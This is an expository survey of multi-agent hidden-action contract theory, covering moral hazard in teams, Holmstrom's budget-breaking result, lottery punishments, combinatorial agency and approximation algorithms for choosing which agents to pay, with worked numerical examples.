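# Hidden-action contracts with several agents: joint outcomes, free-riding and the design of team incentives

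## The hidden-action problem with one agent and with several

A hidden-action problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that she cannot watch. The agent chooses how to act and bears the cost of his choice. The principal sees only the result, which depends partly on chance, so a poor result may mean that the agent was idle or unlucky. Economists also call this moral hazard, and contract theory studies what pay the principal should promise in response. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, give the examples of workers and firms, doctors and patients, and lawyers and clients. They distinguish hidden action from hidden information, where the principal can see what the agent does but not the circumstances in which he does it. Their typical case of hidden information is an expert manager who makes visible investments for reasons that the owner cannot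 check.

When several agents work on one project, the result reflects all their actions, and each agent's best choice may depend on what the others do. The principal has to design the pay and predict how the group will behave under it. Most of the tools for this come from the problem with one agent.

### One agent

The basic model has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes. Each action has a cost to the agent and determines the probability of each outcome, and each outcome gives the principal a reward. One action has zero cost and represents doing no work. Before the agent acts, the principal commits to a contract that specifies a payment for each outcome. She cannot base payments on the agent's action because she does not observe it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and the principal's expected profit is the expected reward minus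 the expected payment.

Two further assumptions are standard in the recent literature. Both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about expected amounts of money, and the agent has limited liability, so no payment to him can be negative. Without limited liability, the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed fee (Stole 1993, *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*). The agent would then bear all gains and costs, so he would choose the first best, the action with the highest reward net of cost. Limited liability rules out this sale because the agent would owe money after a bad outcome.

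Older work instead kept the problem nontrivial by assuming a risk-averse agent. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. Paying him according to the result gives him a reason to work but also exposes him to risk, so the best contract is a compromise between the two. In the numerical version, this contract induces half the effort he would supply if he were observed. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, note that either limited liability or risk aversion is enough to rule out the trivial solutions.

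To find the principal's best contract, many early analyses replaced the requirement that the agent's action be his best one with a weaker condition, that a small change in effort make no first-order difference to him. Mirrlees showed that this shortcut is invalid in general, because an action can meet the weaker condition without being the agent's best choice. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, proposed a different procedure. For each action, the principal finds the payments with the lowest expected cost that make the agent prefer that action to every other. She then chooses the action that leaves her the most after those payments. If the agent is risk-averse and his attitude to risk does not depend on his action, finding the payments for each action is a convex program. Under risk neutrality and limited liability, it is a linear program, the minimisation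 of a linear expression under linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly even when it is large.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. This report adds the labels for the three actions.

| Action | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Cost | Expected reward |
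|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| High effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

If the agent is idle, the principal pays nothing and earns nothing. To get moderate effort, she must pay him at least 1 in expectation, or he would rather be idle. Paying him 2 after reward 7 and nothing otherwise gives him exactly 1 in expectation. He would not choose high effort under this contract, because his expected pay would be 5/3 and his effort cost would be 2. The principal keeps 4 − 1 = 3 in expectation.

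Compared with moderate effort, high effort raises the chance of reward 7 by one third and costs the agent 1 more, so to induce it, the payment after reward 7 must exceed the payment after reward 1 by at least 3. The cheapest way is to pay 3 after reward 7 and nothing after the other outcomes. Expected pay is then 2.5 and the principal keeps 3.5, which makes this the optimal contract. If she could observe the action, she would pay the agent 2, which is his cost, and keep 4. Because the action is hidden, she has to pay him 0.5 more than his cost in expectation.

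This contract pays only after reward 7, because that outcome is 5/3 times as likely under high effort as under moderate effort, while reward 1 is only a third as likely. Paying after reward 1 would raise the agent's expected pay more under moderate effort than under high effort. Payments depend on what an outcome reveals about the action, so a more valuable outcome need not bring higher pay. In an example from Stole with two effort levels, the middle result is the strongest evidence of low effort, so the best scheme for a risk-averse agent pays less after the middle result than after the worst one. There are also actions that no contract can induce. By a result of Hermalin and Katz that Dütting and colleagues restate, this happens exactly when some mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The agent would then prefer the mixture to the intended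 action, because any payment rule based on outcomes gives both the same expected pay.

Optimal contracts can thus look odd, and designing them requires knowing every probability exactly. The usual simple alternative is a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share α of the reward. In the example, the agent chooses moderate effort once α reaches 1/4 and high effort once it reaches 1/2. The principal keeps three quarters of an expected reward of 4 in the first case and half of an expected reward of 6 in the second. Both come to 3, compared with 3.5 from the optimal contract. The linear contract earns less because it must pay the agent even when the reward is 1. With *n* available actions, the optimal contract can earn up to *n* times as much as the best linear one, a bound that Dütting and colleagues take from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. When the project can only succeed or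 fail and failure is worth nothing, as in many models of teams, a linear contract is optimal.

### Several agents

The notation for the general case follows *Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024). Each of *n* agents has a finite set of actions, Aᵢ for agent *i*, and cᵢ(aᵢ) is his cost for action aᵢ. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for each agent. Under profile a, outcome ω occurs with probability Fₐ(ω) and gives the principal a reward of r(ω). A contract now has one payment rule per agent, and pᵢ(ω) ≥ 0 is the payment to agent *i* after outcome ω. The principal wants the profile and payments that maximize the expected value of r(ω) minus all payments.

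Her choice must respect an incentive constraint for each agent. Let a′ be the profile that results when agent *i* switches from aᵢ to a′ᵢ and everyone else stays put. Then, for every action a′ᵢ in Aᵢ,

Σ Fₐ(ω) pᵢ(ω) − cᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ Σ Fₐ′(ω) pᵢ(ω) − cᵢ(a′ᵢ),

where both sums run over all outcomes. The left side is what agent *i* expects from playing his part, and the right side is what he expects from deviating alone. The constraint looks just like the one for a single agent. The difference is that the other agents' actions are inside Fₐ and Fₐ′, so a payment that makes hard work worthwhile for agent *i* when his colleagues work may fail to do so when they are idle.

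*Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) extends Hart and Grossman's model to this setting. The procedure for risk-neutral agents is almost unchanged. One fixes a profile, finds the cheapest payments that satisfy every agent's constraints, and then compares profiles. Once the profile is fixed, the linear program splits into one small program per agent, because agent *i*'s constraints contain only his own payments. The difficulty is the number of profiles to compare, since twenty agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 of them.

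A contract for several agents also defines a game. Once the payments are fixed, each agent's expected earnings depend on the whole profile, and the principal has to predict which profile the agents will play. The usual prediction is a pure Nash equilibrium, a profile from which no single agent gains by deviating, or equivalently one that satisfies all the incentive constraints. Some contracts have no such equilibrium. Suppose that two agents each choose left or right at no cost, that the principal sees only whether they chose alike, and that she pays one agent when they match and the other when they differ. Whatever they do, one of them wants to switch. Other contracts have several equilibria, which causes more difficulty in practice. How multiple equilibria arise depends on how the agents' efforts combine.

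### Substitutes and complements

A project succeeds or fails, with success worth 1, and each agent either works or does not. The reward function f(S) is the probability of success when the agents in the set S work. The marginal contribution of agent *i* to S is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). The agents are substitutes (f is submodular) if marginal contributions never grow as the set gets larger, and complements (f is supermodular) if they never shrink.

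*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) describes two agents whose efforts are substitutes. Working costs each agent 0.25, and the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works and 0.75 if both do. An agent who works alone adds 0.5 to the probability of success, so a share of 1/2 of the reward just covers his cost, and the principal keeps 0.25. When both work, each adds only 0.25, so each would need the whole reward to cover his cost, and the principal would have to promise twice the reward. She therefore hires only one agent, and it does not matter which. The reward minus all costs is 0.25 whether one agent works or both do, so hiring both is more expensive for the principal only because the actions are hidden.

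Suppose instead that the agents' efforts are complements. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if one agent works and 0.8 if both do, and working costs each agent 0.12. The principal promises each agent a quarter of the reward. If both work, each expects 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.08. An agent who stopped would expect only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so neither wants to stop, and the principal keeps 0.4 in expectation. If both are idle, the principal earns nothing, and neither agent wants to start alone because doing so would yield 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.12 = −0.07. Both profiles are therefore pure Nash equilibria of the same contract.

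The single-agent model has a milder version of this problem. An agent may be indifferent between two actions, and theorists then assume he chooses the one the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the payments would break the tie. A tiny change doesn't solve the problem for the pair of complements, because in each equilibrium the agents strictly prefer not to change their actions.

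Most of the literature deals with this by selecting an equilibrium. Cacciamani and colleagues define a contract as a set of payments together with a recommended profile, which must be an equilibrium under those payments. They say that earlier papers achieved the same result by assuming that the agents play the equilibrium best for the principal. Under either approach, the calculated profit is what the principal earns if the agents coordinate as she would like. Such coordination is plausible in the example, since both agents do better when both work. Under other contracts, the agents' favourite equilibrium may be one that hurts her, and Mookherjee discussed difficulties with the Nash assumption as early as 1984. The principal can avoid this problem by setting payments that make the equilibrium she wants the only one, but this usually costs her more.

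### Two kinds of dependence between agents

Substitutes and complements are externalities in production, because one agent's action changes what another agent's action achieves. Free-riding can occur without any such externality. Suppose that two partners split their joint output equally, and each can add 10 to it at a cost of 6, whatever the other does. Each receives only 5 of the 10 he adds, so neither works, solely because of the sharing rule, although the work of each is worth more than it costs. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) identified free-riding and competition as the two features that distinguish the problem with many agents, and argued that a principal is useful because she can run pay schemes in which total pay differs from the team's output.

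A production externality can also exist without free-riding. In Feldman's example, when only one agent has a share, his idle colleague has no pay to free-ride on, but if the colleague did work, the first agent's effort would add 0.25 instead of 0.5. Changing the shares can eliminate free-riding but doesn't change the technology. Both effects are present when the principal pays several agents for a joint success. Each of the complements above would collect 0.05 while doing nothing, because his colleague works, and his pay for working has to exceed that amount.

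The cases that follow vary this model in three respects. First, the principal usually observes a single joint result, but in one case she observes a separate result for each agent. Second, the agents may choose whether to work, choose from a longer list of actions, divide their effort among a bundle of tasks, set effort on a continuous scale, or choose from a set of actions that the principal knows only in part. Third, many of the models assume that the agents play the pure Nash equilibrium that is best for the principal. In one model she can instead send private recommendations, which leads to correlated equilibrium, and in another the contract must work in every equilibrium it allows. The partnership comes first because it has no principal to keep what the agents do not receive.

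## A partnership that shares all its output

In a partnership, the agents own the project and divide what it earns among themselves, as in many law firms, medical practices and worker cooperatives. Their pay satisfies budget balance, meaning the payments add up exactly to the output, and no principal takes a profit. In his 1982 article on teams, Holmstrom proved that under standard assumptions, no division of the output leads every partner to work as hard as is efficient.

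### Why no division works

Each of *n* partners chooses an effort eᵢ ≥ 0 at a cost of cᵢ(eᵢ). The efforts alone determine the output x, and both output and costs change smoothly with effort. The partners see only the total output, so partner *i*'s share, sᵢ(x), can depend only on x. A share may be negative, which amounts to a fine, but the shares must add up to x for every x. Every partner does some work in the first best.

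At the first best, the last bit of each partner's effort adds exactly as much output as it costs him:

∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, each partner compares his cost with what he personally receives. If the sharing rule is smooth, this gives

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every partner, which means that each partner bears the full loss when output falls by a small amount. The slopes then add up to *n*, the number of partners. But budget balance requires them to add up to 1, because the partners together lose only what the project loses. These requirements contradict each other whenever there are two or more partners.

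The argument so far leaves open whether a rule with sudden jumps in pay could do better. To rule this out, Holmstrom considers a small shortfall ε in output, which any partner could cause alone by cutting his effort slightly. Output would be the same whoever was responsible, so pay cannot depend on who it was. To deter partner *i*, the rule must cut his pay by at least the effort cost he would save, which is approximately ε near the first best. The same is true of every other partner, so total pay must fall by about *n*ε. But under budget balance, total pay falls only as much as output, which is ε. Jumps don't help, because a jump that lowers one partner's pay must raise another's.

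The loss can be large. Suppose output is the sum of the efforts, effort e costs e²/2, and the n partners share output equally. The efficient effort is 1, which gives each partner a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But a partner who receives only 1/n of what he adds maximizes e/n − e²/2, so he chooses an effort of 1/n. Total output is then 1 for any n, and each partner's surplus is 1/n − 1/(2n²), which is 0.375 with two partners and 0.095 with ten.

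In large groups the individual incentive almost disappears. 鵜野 (2024) illustrates this in a Japanese review, *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisations"), with a bonus plan that the chemical company Du Pont introduced in its fibres division in 1988. If a marketing specialist saved the division $10,000 and half of this went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her own bonus would rise by 25 cents.

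Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share* that constant shares can sustain any level of performance that a more elaborate budget-balancing rule can. In the example with two partners, equal shares are the best constant shares, so 0.375 each is the most they can get in a pure Nash equilibrium.

### An outsider who breaks the budget

The contradiction disappears if total pay can differ from output. Under a group penalty, for example, each partner receives a fixed amount bᵢ, larger than his effort cost, if output reaches the efficient level, and nobody is paid if it falls short. With two partners in the example, each gets 1 if output is at least 2. A partner who does his part nets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one who slacks gets no pay. The penalty works for a team of any size because everyone loses all their pay if even one partner slacks.

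The partners cannot credibly impose this penalty on themselves. If output came to 1.9, they would all rather abandon the agreement and share the 1.9 than throw it away. Holmstrom therefore gives the forfeited output to an outsider, who supplies no effort and benefits from enforcing the contract. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker.

The other standard rule pays each partner the total output minus a constant. Each partner then gains or loses the full amount of any change in output, as efficiency requires. In the example, a constant of *n* − 1 lets the budget breaker break even at the efficient output of *n*. She collects *n* − 1 for each unit by which output falls short of *n* and pays *n* − 1 for each unit above it.

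The two rules differ in how reliably they lead to the first best. Under the group penalty with two partners, a partner who expects the other to be idle would have to supply an effort of 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. Both partners staying idle is therefore a second equilibrium. Under the rule of output minus a constant, an effort of 1 is best for each partner whatever the others do, so this is the only equilibrium. However, this rule requires partners to be able to pay if output falls short. With ten partners the constant is 9, so at an output of 8 each of them owes 1.

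Holmstrom also suggested a version with bonds, in which the partners pay in advance and each then receives the whole output. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, objects that this does not specify who is penalized, or what happens to the bonds, if output falls short.

Budget breaking suggested a new explanation of why firms have owners. Alchian and Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs someone to monitor its members, and that the monitor should keep the residual profit as an incentive to monitor well. In Holmstrom's account, the owner only has to break the budget and doesn't need to monitor anyone. He concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labor have an advantage over partnerships.

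A partner can also take on this role if he stops working. Suppose that nine of ten partners each receive the output x minus 8.05, and the tenth receives the remainder, 72.45 − 8x. The nine choose an effort of 1. The tenth stays idle, because more output would reduce his pay. Each of the ten ends up with 0.45, compared with 0.095 under equal shares. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since at the first best the tenth partner would work too. Legros suggests that partners might rotate the job of manager for this reason.

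### The outsider's interest in failure

A budget breaker earns more when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, point out that this creates a new hidden-action problem on her side. In the two-partner example with a group penalty, she earns nothing if output is 2. If she secretly offers one partner 1.1 to reduce his effort to 0.9, output is 1.9 and all of it goes to her, so she keeps 0.8 after paying the bribe. The bribed partner earns about 0.7 instead of 0.5, while his colleague works and is paid nothing.

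Paying each partner the total output minus a constant is no safer. With ten partners, the outsider gains 9 if one of them stops working, while that partner loses only 0.5 after saving his effort, so a small bribe would persuade him to stop. Eswaran and Kotwal give this problem as one reason why budget breaking is less common than supervision, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervising.

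In 鵜野's account of the debate that followed, Gaynor replied in 1989 that partners can usually see their own output. In a model without chance, any shortfall means someone slacked, and the partners could dismiss an outsider they suspect of collusion. Competition from other outsiders willing to do the job for nothing would also discipline her. Even if only she saw the output, she would gain nothing from failure if she were paid a fixed fee.

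Hammond and Miller replied in 1992 that partners with the power to dismiss the outsider could also take back the forfeited output, so the penalty would no longer be credible. If chance affects output, a shortfall doesn't prove that anyone slacked. Workers also can't always observe output easily. A union representative at Du Pont asked how employees could check whether the division had met its profit target. With a fixed fee, someone still has to receive the forfeited output, and that recipient, even a charity, would gain by bribing a partner to slack.

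This last point seems to answer Gaynor's strongest reply, because a fee only moves the interest in failure to another recipient. But the bribe is hard to rely on, because the partner has to slack before the outsider pays him, and a court is unlikely to enforce such a secret promise. The objection therefore matters most where the outsider and a partner have some other reason to trust each other.

### Punishment by lottery

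If the partners are risk-averse, they don't need an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposes that they share the output as planned when it reaches the efficient level and hold a lottery when it doesn't. In his "massacre" contract, a randomly chosen partner receives the whole output and a fine from each of the others. In the "scapegoat" contract, a randomly chosen partner pays a fine, and the others share the fine and the output.

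Suppose three partners should produce 3 but produce only 2.9, and each can pay a fine of at most 5. In the massacre, two partners chosen at random pay 5 each and the third receives 12.9. With a scapegoat, one partner chosen at random pays 5 and the other two receive 3.95 each. Both lotteries distribute exactly 2.9, so the budget balances and the average pay is about 0.97. A risk-neutral partner would care only about this average, so the lottery would not deter him. A risk-averse partner also suffers from the uncertainty, and this extra loss can outweigh the effort he saves by slacking. Both contracts work if the partners are sufficiently risk-averse or can pay large enough fines.

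The massacre is the more effective of the two because it is riskier. Rasmusen proves that if any budget-balancing contract that treats identical partners alike achieves the first best, the massacre does too. Risk aversion is an obstacle to the first best with a single agent, but it helps here because the partners face no risk as long as they all work.

No one can count on gaining from low output under this contract, but the partners may still be tempted to abandon it. After seeing a low output but before drawing lots, they would all prefer an ordinary division. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw immediately, or even before the output is known. After the draw, the winner will block any change. The contract is harder to defend when output depends partly on luck, because partners who worked hard would sometimes face the massacre. Rasmusen calls the absence of such uncertainty a major weakness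 of his model and adds that the contract may also have inefficient equilibria.

### When output reveals who did not slack

Holmstrom's proof depends on every partner being able to cause the same small shortfall. Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, worked out exactly when this prevents efficiency for risk-neutral partners. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates their condition. The partners can sustain the first best with a balanced budget if and only if, for every output that each of them could have caused by deviating alone, the effort costs they would each have saved by doing so add up to no more than the loss of output.

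With two partners in the running example, each could cause a shortfall of *d* by reducing his effort to 1 − *d*. Each would save d − d²/2, so their savings add up to 2d − d². This is more than *d* for any *d* between 0 and 1, so the condition fails. It always fails when output and costs are smooth and the efficient efforts can be either raised or lowered.

If some partner could not have caused the observed output alone, the condition places no limit on how the others are punished, because that partner can receive their fines and so act as a budget breaker inside the team. In the earlier example, two partners can each add 10 to output at a cost of 6. If either stops, output falls by 10, which is less than the sum of what each would save by stopping, 12, so no budget-balancing rule makes both of them work. If the second partner adds 11 instead, output is 21 when both work, and they split it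 equally. An output of 11 means that the first partner was idle, and an output of 10 means that the second was. Giving all the output to the one who worked is enough to keep both working, without fines.

When partners choose from a finite list of efforts, two partners' deviations lead to exactly the same output only by coincidence. Legros and Matthews therefore find that almost all such partnerships can be efficient. In practice, this depends on measuring output precisely. If chance could move output by 1 in either direction, an output of 10 or 11 would no longer identify the idle partner. Legros and Matsushima (1991) give the corresponding condition for random output. They also find that when fines are limited, the limits affect efficiency only through their average across partners.

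Efficiency is also possible when the partners' efforts are perfect complements. Suppose two partners produce twice the lower of their efforts, and effort again costs e²/2. The efficient effort is 1. Under equal shares, a partner who falls below his colleague loses 1 for each unit of effort he withholds, which is just enough to keep him at 1. Extra effort by one partner alone adds nothing, so output is not smooth at this point, and any lower effort is also an equilibrium if both partners choose it.

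Even a smooth partnership can come close to the first best if one partner is occasionally idle. Legros shows this in the example with two partners whose efforts add up. In his solution both partners randomize, but he and Matthews later showed that only one needs to. Let the first partner choose an effort of 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise do nothing, while the second always chooses 1. If output is at least 1, the first partner receives (x − 1)²/2 and the second receives the rest. If output is below 1, the second pays a fine of 25 to the first, who also keeps the output.

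The first partner's pay exactly covers his effort cost, whatever he does, so he is willing to randomize. He cannot push output below 1 because the second partner contributes 1. The second partner would gain 0.25 by halving his effort if he were sure that the first was working. But there is a 1% chance that the first is idle, in which case output would be 0.5 and the second would have to pay the fine, and this risk is enough to keep his effort at 1. Their expected joint surplus is 0.995, compared with 0.75 under equal shares and 1 at the first best, and they can divide it with a fixed transfer.

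Neither partner pays the fine in equilibrium, but the threat has to be credible. To come closer to the first best, the partners need larger fines. If the first partner is idle only one time in a thousand, the fine has to be about 250. The prediction is also fragile, because the first partner is indifferent between all his efforts and so has no reason to choose these particular probabilities. If he always worked, the second would slack. Legros also considers a random device that privately tells each partner what to do, an idea developed in later work on mediated partnerships.

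With a little more information, a partnership can do without both the outsider and the large fines. Miller considers three or more partners, one of whom sees what at least one other does and files a report. Suppose he sees some of the others but not all. If output is low after a good report, someone he could not see is at fault, and the forfeited money can go to the partners he did see. After a bad report, the money goes to those he could not see. The observer's pay induces him to work and report honestly, and the first best is an equilibrium with a balanced budget and limited fines. This doesn't help when there are only two partners, because nobody else is left to receive the money. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a ranking of the partners' efforts can also be enough, using a form of relative performance pay that always distributes the whole output.

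## One project, many workers, and a choice to work or not

A principal who keeps part of the output escapes the partnership's problem, because her payments no longer have to add up to the output. She wants the highest profit for herself, whereas the partners wanted the highest total surplus, and she may do best by paying only some of the agents. *Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) focuses on the choice of whom to pay. In one of its examples, the links of a computer network belong to different firms, and the sender of a message sees whether it arrives but not how much priority each firm gave it.

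The basic model is the one used earlier for substitutes and complements, where f(S) is the probability of success when the agents in the set S work. Working costs agent *i* cᵢ. The principal pays only if the project succeeds. If a contract has several equilibria, she can suggest the one she prefers.

### The smallest share that makes an agent work

Let success be worth 1, and suppose the principal wants exactly the agents in S to work. She promises agent *i* a share αᵢ of the reward. If the rest of the team works, he expects αᵢ f(S) − cᵢ from working and αᵢ f(S∖{i}) from doing nothing, where S∖{i} is the team without him. He is willing to work if

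αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S∖{i})).

The denominator is his marginal contribution. Agents outside S get no share and so have no reason to work. If the principal gives each member of S the smallest share that is enough, she keeps

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S∖{i}))) · f(S)

in expectation, where the sum runs over the members of S. Designing the contract then comes down to finding the set with the highest g.

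At the smallest share that makes him willing to work, an agent nets what he could collect by free-riding. In the earlier example of two complements, each agent's work costs him 0.12 and raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8, so he needs a share of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. The principal keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and each agent nets 0.04, the same as he would expect if he alone stopped working.

In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) apply the formula to the pair of substitutes from the first section, each with a cost of 0.25. One worker needs half the reward, while two would each need all of it, so g is 0.25 with one worker and (1 − 2) × 0.75 = −0.75 with two. The second worker is expensive because he needs a large share himself and because his work halves the difference his colleague's work makes, so the colleague's share has to double.

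The example also shows why the best team is hard to find. The reward function f rises with each added worker, but by less each time, and many algorithms can exploit this pattern. The principal's profit g rises from 0 to 0.25 and then falls to −0.75, so those algorithms don't apply to it directly.

### How the team grows with the value of success

*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), the journal version, works out two extreme cases. Each of two agents has his own task, which succeeds with probability 3/4 if he works and 1/4 if he doesn't. Working costs 1, and the project's success is worth *v* to the principal. The agents are complements if the project needs both tasks to succeed and substitutes if one success is enough.

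| Agents who work | Chance of success if both tasks must succeed | Pay per worker after success | Chance of success if one task is enough | Pay per worker after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | – | 7/16 | – |
| 1 | 3/16 | 8 | 13/16 | 8/3 |
| 2 | 9/16 | 8/3 | 15/16 | 8 |

If both tasks must succeed, the principal's profit is *v*/16 with no paid agents, 3*v*/16 − 3/2 with one and 9*v*/16 − 3 with two. The principal never does best by paying just one agent. She pays nobody when *v* is below 6 and both agents when it is above 6.

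If one success is enough, she pays nobody until *v* reaches about 5.8. She then pays one agent, and adds the second only when *v* exceeds 308/3, or about 103. If she could observe effort, she would pay each agent only his cost of 1, and the second would be worth hiring once *v* exceeded 8.

The pattern holds for any number of identical agents. The principal hires everyone or no one when all tasks must succeed, and adds agents one at a time when a single success is enough. Babaioff and colleagues draw the testable prediction that a small change in a project's value may massively change the size of a team of complements, but change a team of substitutes only gradually.

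When the agents differ, the principal may pass over the most productive one. Suppose success is worth 200 and working costs each of three agents 1. Agent 1 working alone succeeds with probability 0.95, while agents 2 and 3 would each succeed alone with probability 0.01. Agents 2 and 3 together succeed with probability 0.99, and agents 1 and 3 with probability 0.9901. Agent 1 is therefore more productive than agent 2, both alone and with agent 3. But agent 3 adds only 0.04 to agent 1's probability of success and needs a payment of about 25, whereas he adds 0.98 to agent 2's and needs about 1. The principal earns about 196 from agents 2 and 3, compared with 189 from agent 1 alone and about 172 from agents 1 and 3. If she could observe effort, she would always prefer the more productive of two agents with equal costs.

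### What hidden effort costs the principal

Babaioff and colleagues measure the loss from hidden effort by dividing the profit the principal would make if she saw who worked by the profit she makes when she doesn't, and taking the largest value of this ratio over all *v*. When both tasks must succeed, the largest ratio is 11/3, at *v* = 6, where the profits are 11/8 and 3/8. With *n* agents and the same probabilities, it is 3ⁿ⁻¹ + 2/3, which is almost 20,000 for ten agents. For complements in general, the ratio has no upper limit. For substitutes with equal costs, it never exceeds 2*n*, and in the example with two agents it is only 19/13.

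They conclude that monitoring is more likely to pay off for complements. However, a principal deciding whether to buy monitoring cares about how much profit she would gain, and the ratio can be a poor guide to that. At *v* = 100, observing effort would add only 1 to her profit in the example where both tasks must succeed, because she hires both agents either way and would only pay them less. Where one success is enough, it would add about 12.7, mostly because she could then profitably hire the second agent. The huge ratios for complements arise at values where her profit without monitoring is close to zero.

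### Unpaid help that lowers profit

A principal can earn more by refusing free help when that help encourages free-riding. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2009), in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, give an example in which a project succeeds if either of two tasks does. Each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.2 if he doesn't. Working costs an agent 1, and the project's success is worth 4 to the principal. She pays only one agent. If the other stays on the project unpaid and makes no effort, the project succeeds with probability 0.84 if the paid agent works and 0.36 if he doesn't. To get him to work, she must pay him 1/0.48, or about 2.08, on success, and she earns 1.61 on average. If she removes the unpaid agent, the two probabilities fall to 0.8 and 0.2, the payment falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and she earns 1.87.

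This never happens if effort by some agents raises the marginal contributions of the others. When a project's success depends on which separate tasks succeed, the problem can be ruled out for all probabilities only if every task must succeed. It would also disappear if effort were visible to the principal, who could then pay the working agent his cost and keep the free help.

The same effect can influence how a firm organises its staff. Suppose a product has two parts and two workers can make each part. The firm can pool the workers, so that any good first part can go with any good second part, or split them into two pairs that each make a whole product. The pool is always more likely to deliver. But with the same costs and probabilities as before and a success worth 110, the principal earns about 76 from separate pairs and about 74 from the pool. In the pool she pays only one worker per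 part, since paying a second would make the first worker's effort matter less to the outcome, while in the pairs she pays all four. The advantage of separate pairs is small, and it disappears when success is valuable enough.

### Finding a good team among many agents

With a hundred agents there are about 10³⁰ possible teams, too many to list. Algorithms therefore learn about f through two kinds of query. A value query returns the reward f(S) of a chosen set S. A demand query takes a price for each agent and returns the set with the highest reward minus the prices of its members. Feldman explains that demand queries are more powerful because a modest number of them can replace a value query, but for many reward functions a modest number of value queries cannot replace a demand query.

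Babaioff and colleagues proved in 2006 that finding the exact optimum can take a number of value queries that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Later researchers have looked for teams that earn at least a fixed fraction of the best profit, and how well this works depends on the class of reward function. With additive rewards, each agent adds a fixed amount. Submodular rewards, where an agent's marginal contribution never grows as others join, are a wider class. XOS rewards are wider again and arise, for example, when a team can follow any of several plans, each agent adds a fixed amount under each plan, and the team uses the plan that gives the highest total. Subadditive rewards require only that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately.

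Dütting and colleagues found a method that guarantees a constant fraction of the best profit when rewards are submodular or XOS. Let S* be the best team and F its expected reward. To explain the idea, they assume that the algorithm is given F, but not S*, and that no single agent accounts for much of F.

Write mᵢ for agent *i*'s marginal contribution to his team. Since S* doesn't lose money, the shares cᵢ/mᵢ of its members add up to at most 1. For submodular and XOS rewards, the marginal contributions of a team add up to no more than its reward, here F. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

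Σ √cᵢ = Σ √(cᵢ/mᵢ) · √mᵢ ≤ √F.

This suggests a price for each agent proportional to the square root of his cost, pᵢ = ½√(cᵢF). These prices are used only in the calculation, and nobody pays them. The prices of the members of S* add up to at most F/2.

The algorithm now makes a demand query at these prices and obtains a set T that maximizes the reward minus the total price. This difference is at least F − F/2 for S*, so f(T) is at least F/2. Each member of T also contributes at least his price, because otherwise removing him would increase the difference.

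The principal may still be unable to afford T. In the example of two substitutes, F is 0.5 and each price is about 0.18, so the demand set contains both agents, and hiring both loses money. The last step therefore removes agents. A team U is affordable if each member contributes at least √(2cᵢ f(U)), because his share is then at most mᵢ/(2f(U)) and the shares total at most 1/2. Removing agents from T lowers this threshold. The algorithm removes them until f(U) lies between F/64 and F/32, while ensuring that each remaining agent keeps at least half of his marginal contribution. He then contributes at least ¼√(cᵢF), which meets the condition. The principal keeps at least half of f(U), which is at least F/128. Because F is more than the best possible profit, the principal earns more than 1/128 of that profit.

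For submodular rewards, removing agents is straightforward because the marginal contributions of those who stay can only rise. For XOS rewards they can fall, and the main technical step in the proof is showing that a suitable order of removal still exists. The full algorithm drops the two simplifying assumptions, partly by trying many values of F. The benchmark for its result is the best pure Nash equilibrium, which mixed or correlated equilibria could improve on by at most a constant factor.

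A guarantee of this kind can be too weak to be useful. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) report in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* that the original method guaranteed only 1/258 of the best profit for submodular rewards, and 1/643 without demand queries. They raised these fractions to about 30% and 16% by also guessing the total payment to the best team. Both are worst-case figures, so the method may do much better on a typical project.

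### Where approximation stops working

Even when rewards are additive, the best contract is hard to find exactly. The share each agent needs then does not depend on what his colleagues do, so the problem resembles filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Dütting and colleagues show that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of *n*) unless P = NP. But a polynomial-time approximation scheme can come within any chosen percentage of the best profit.

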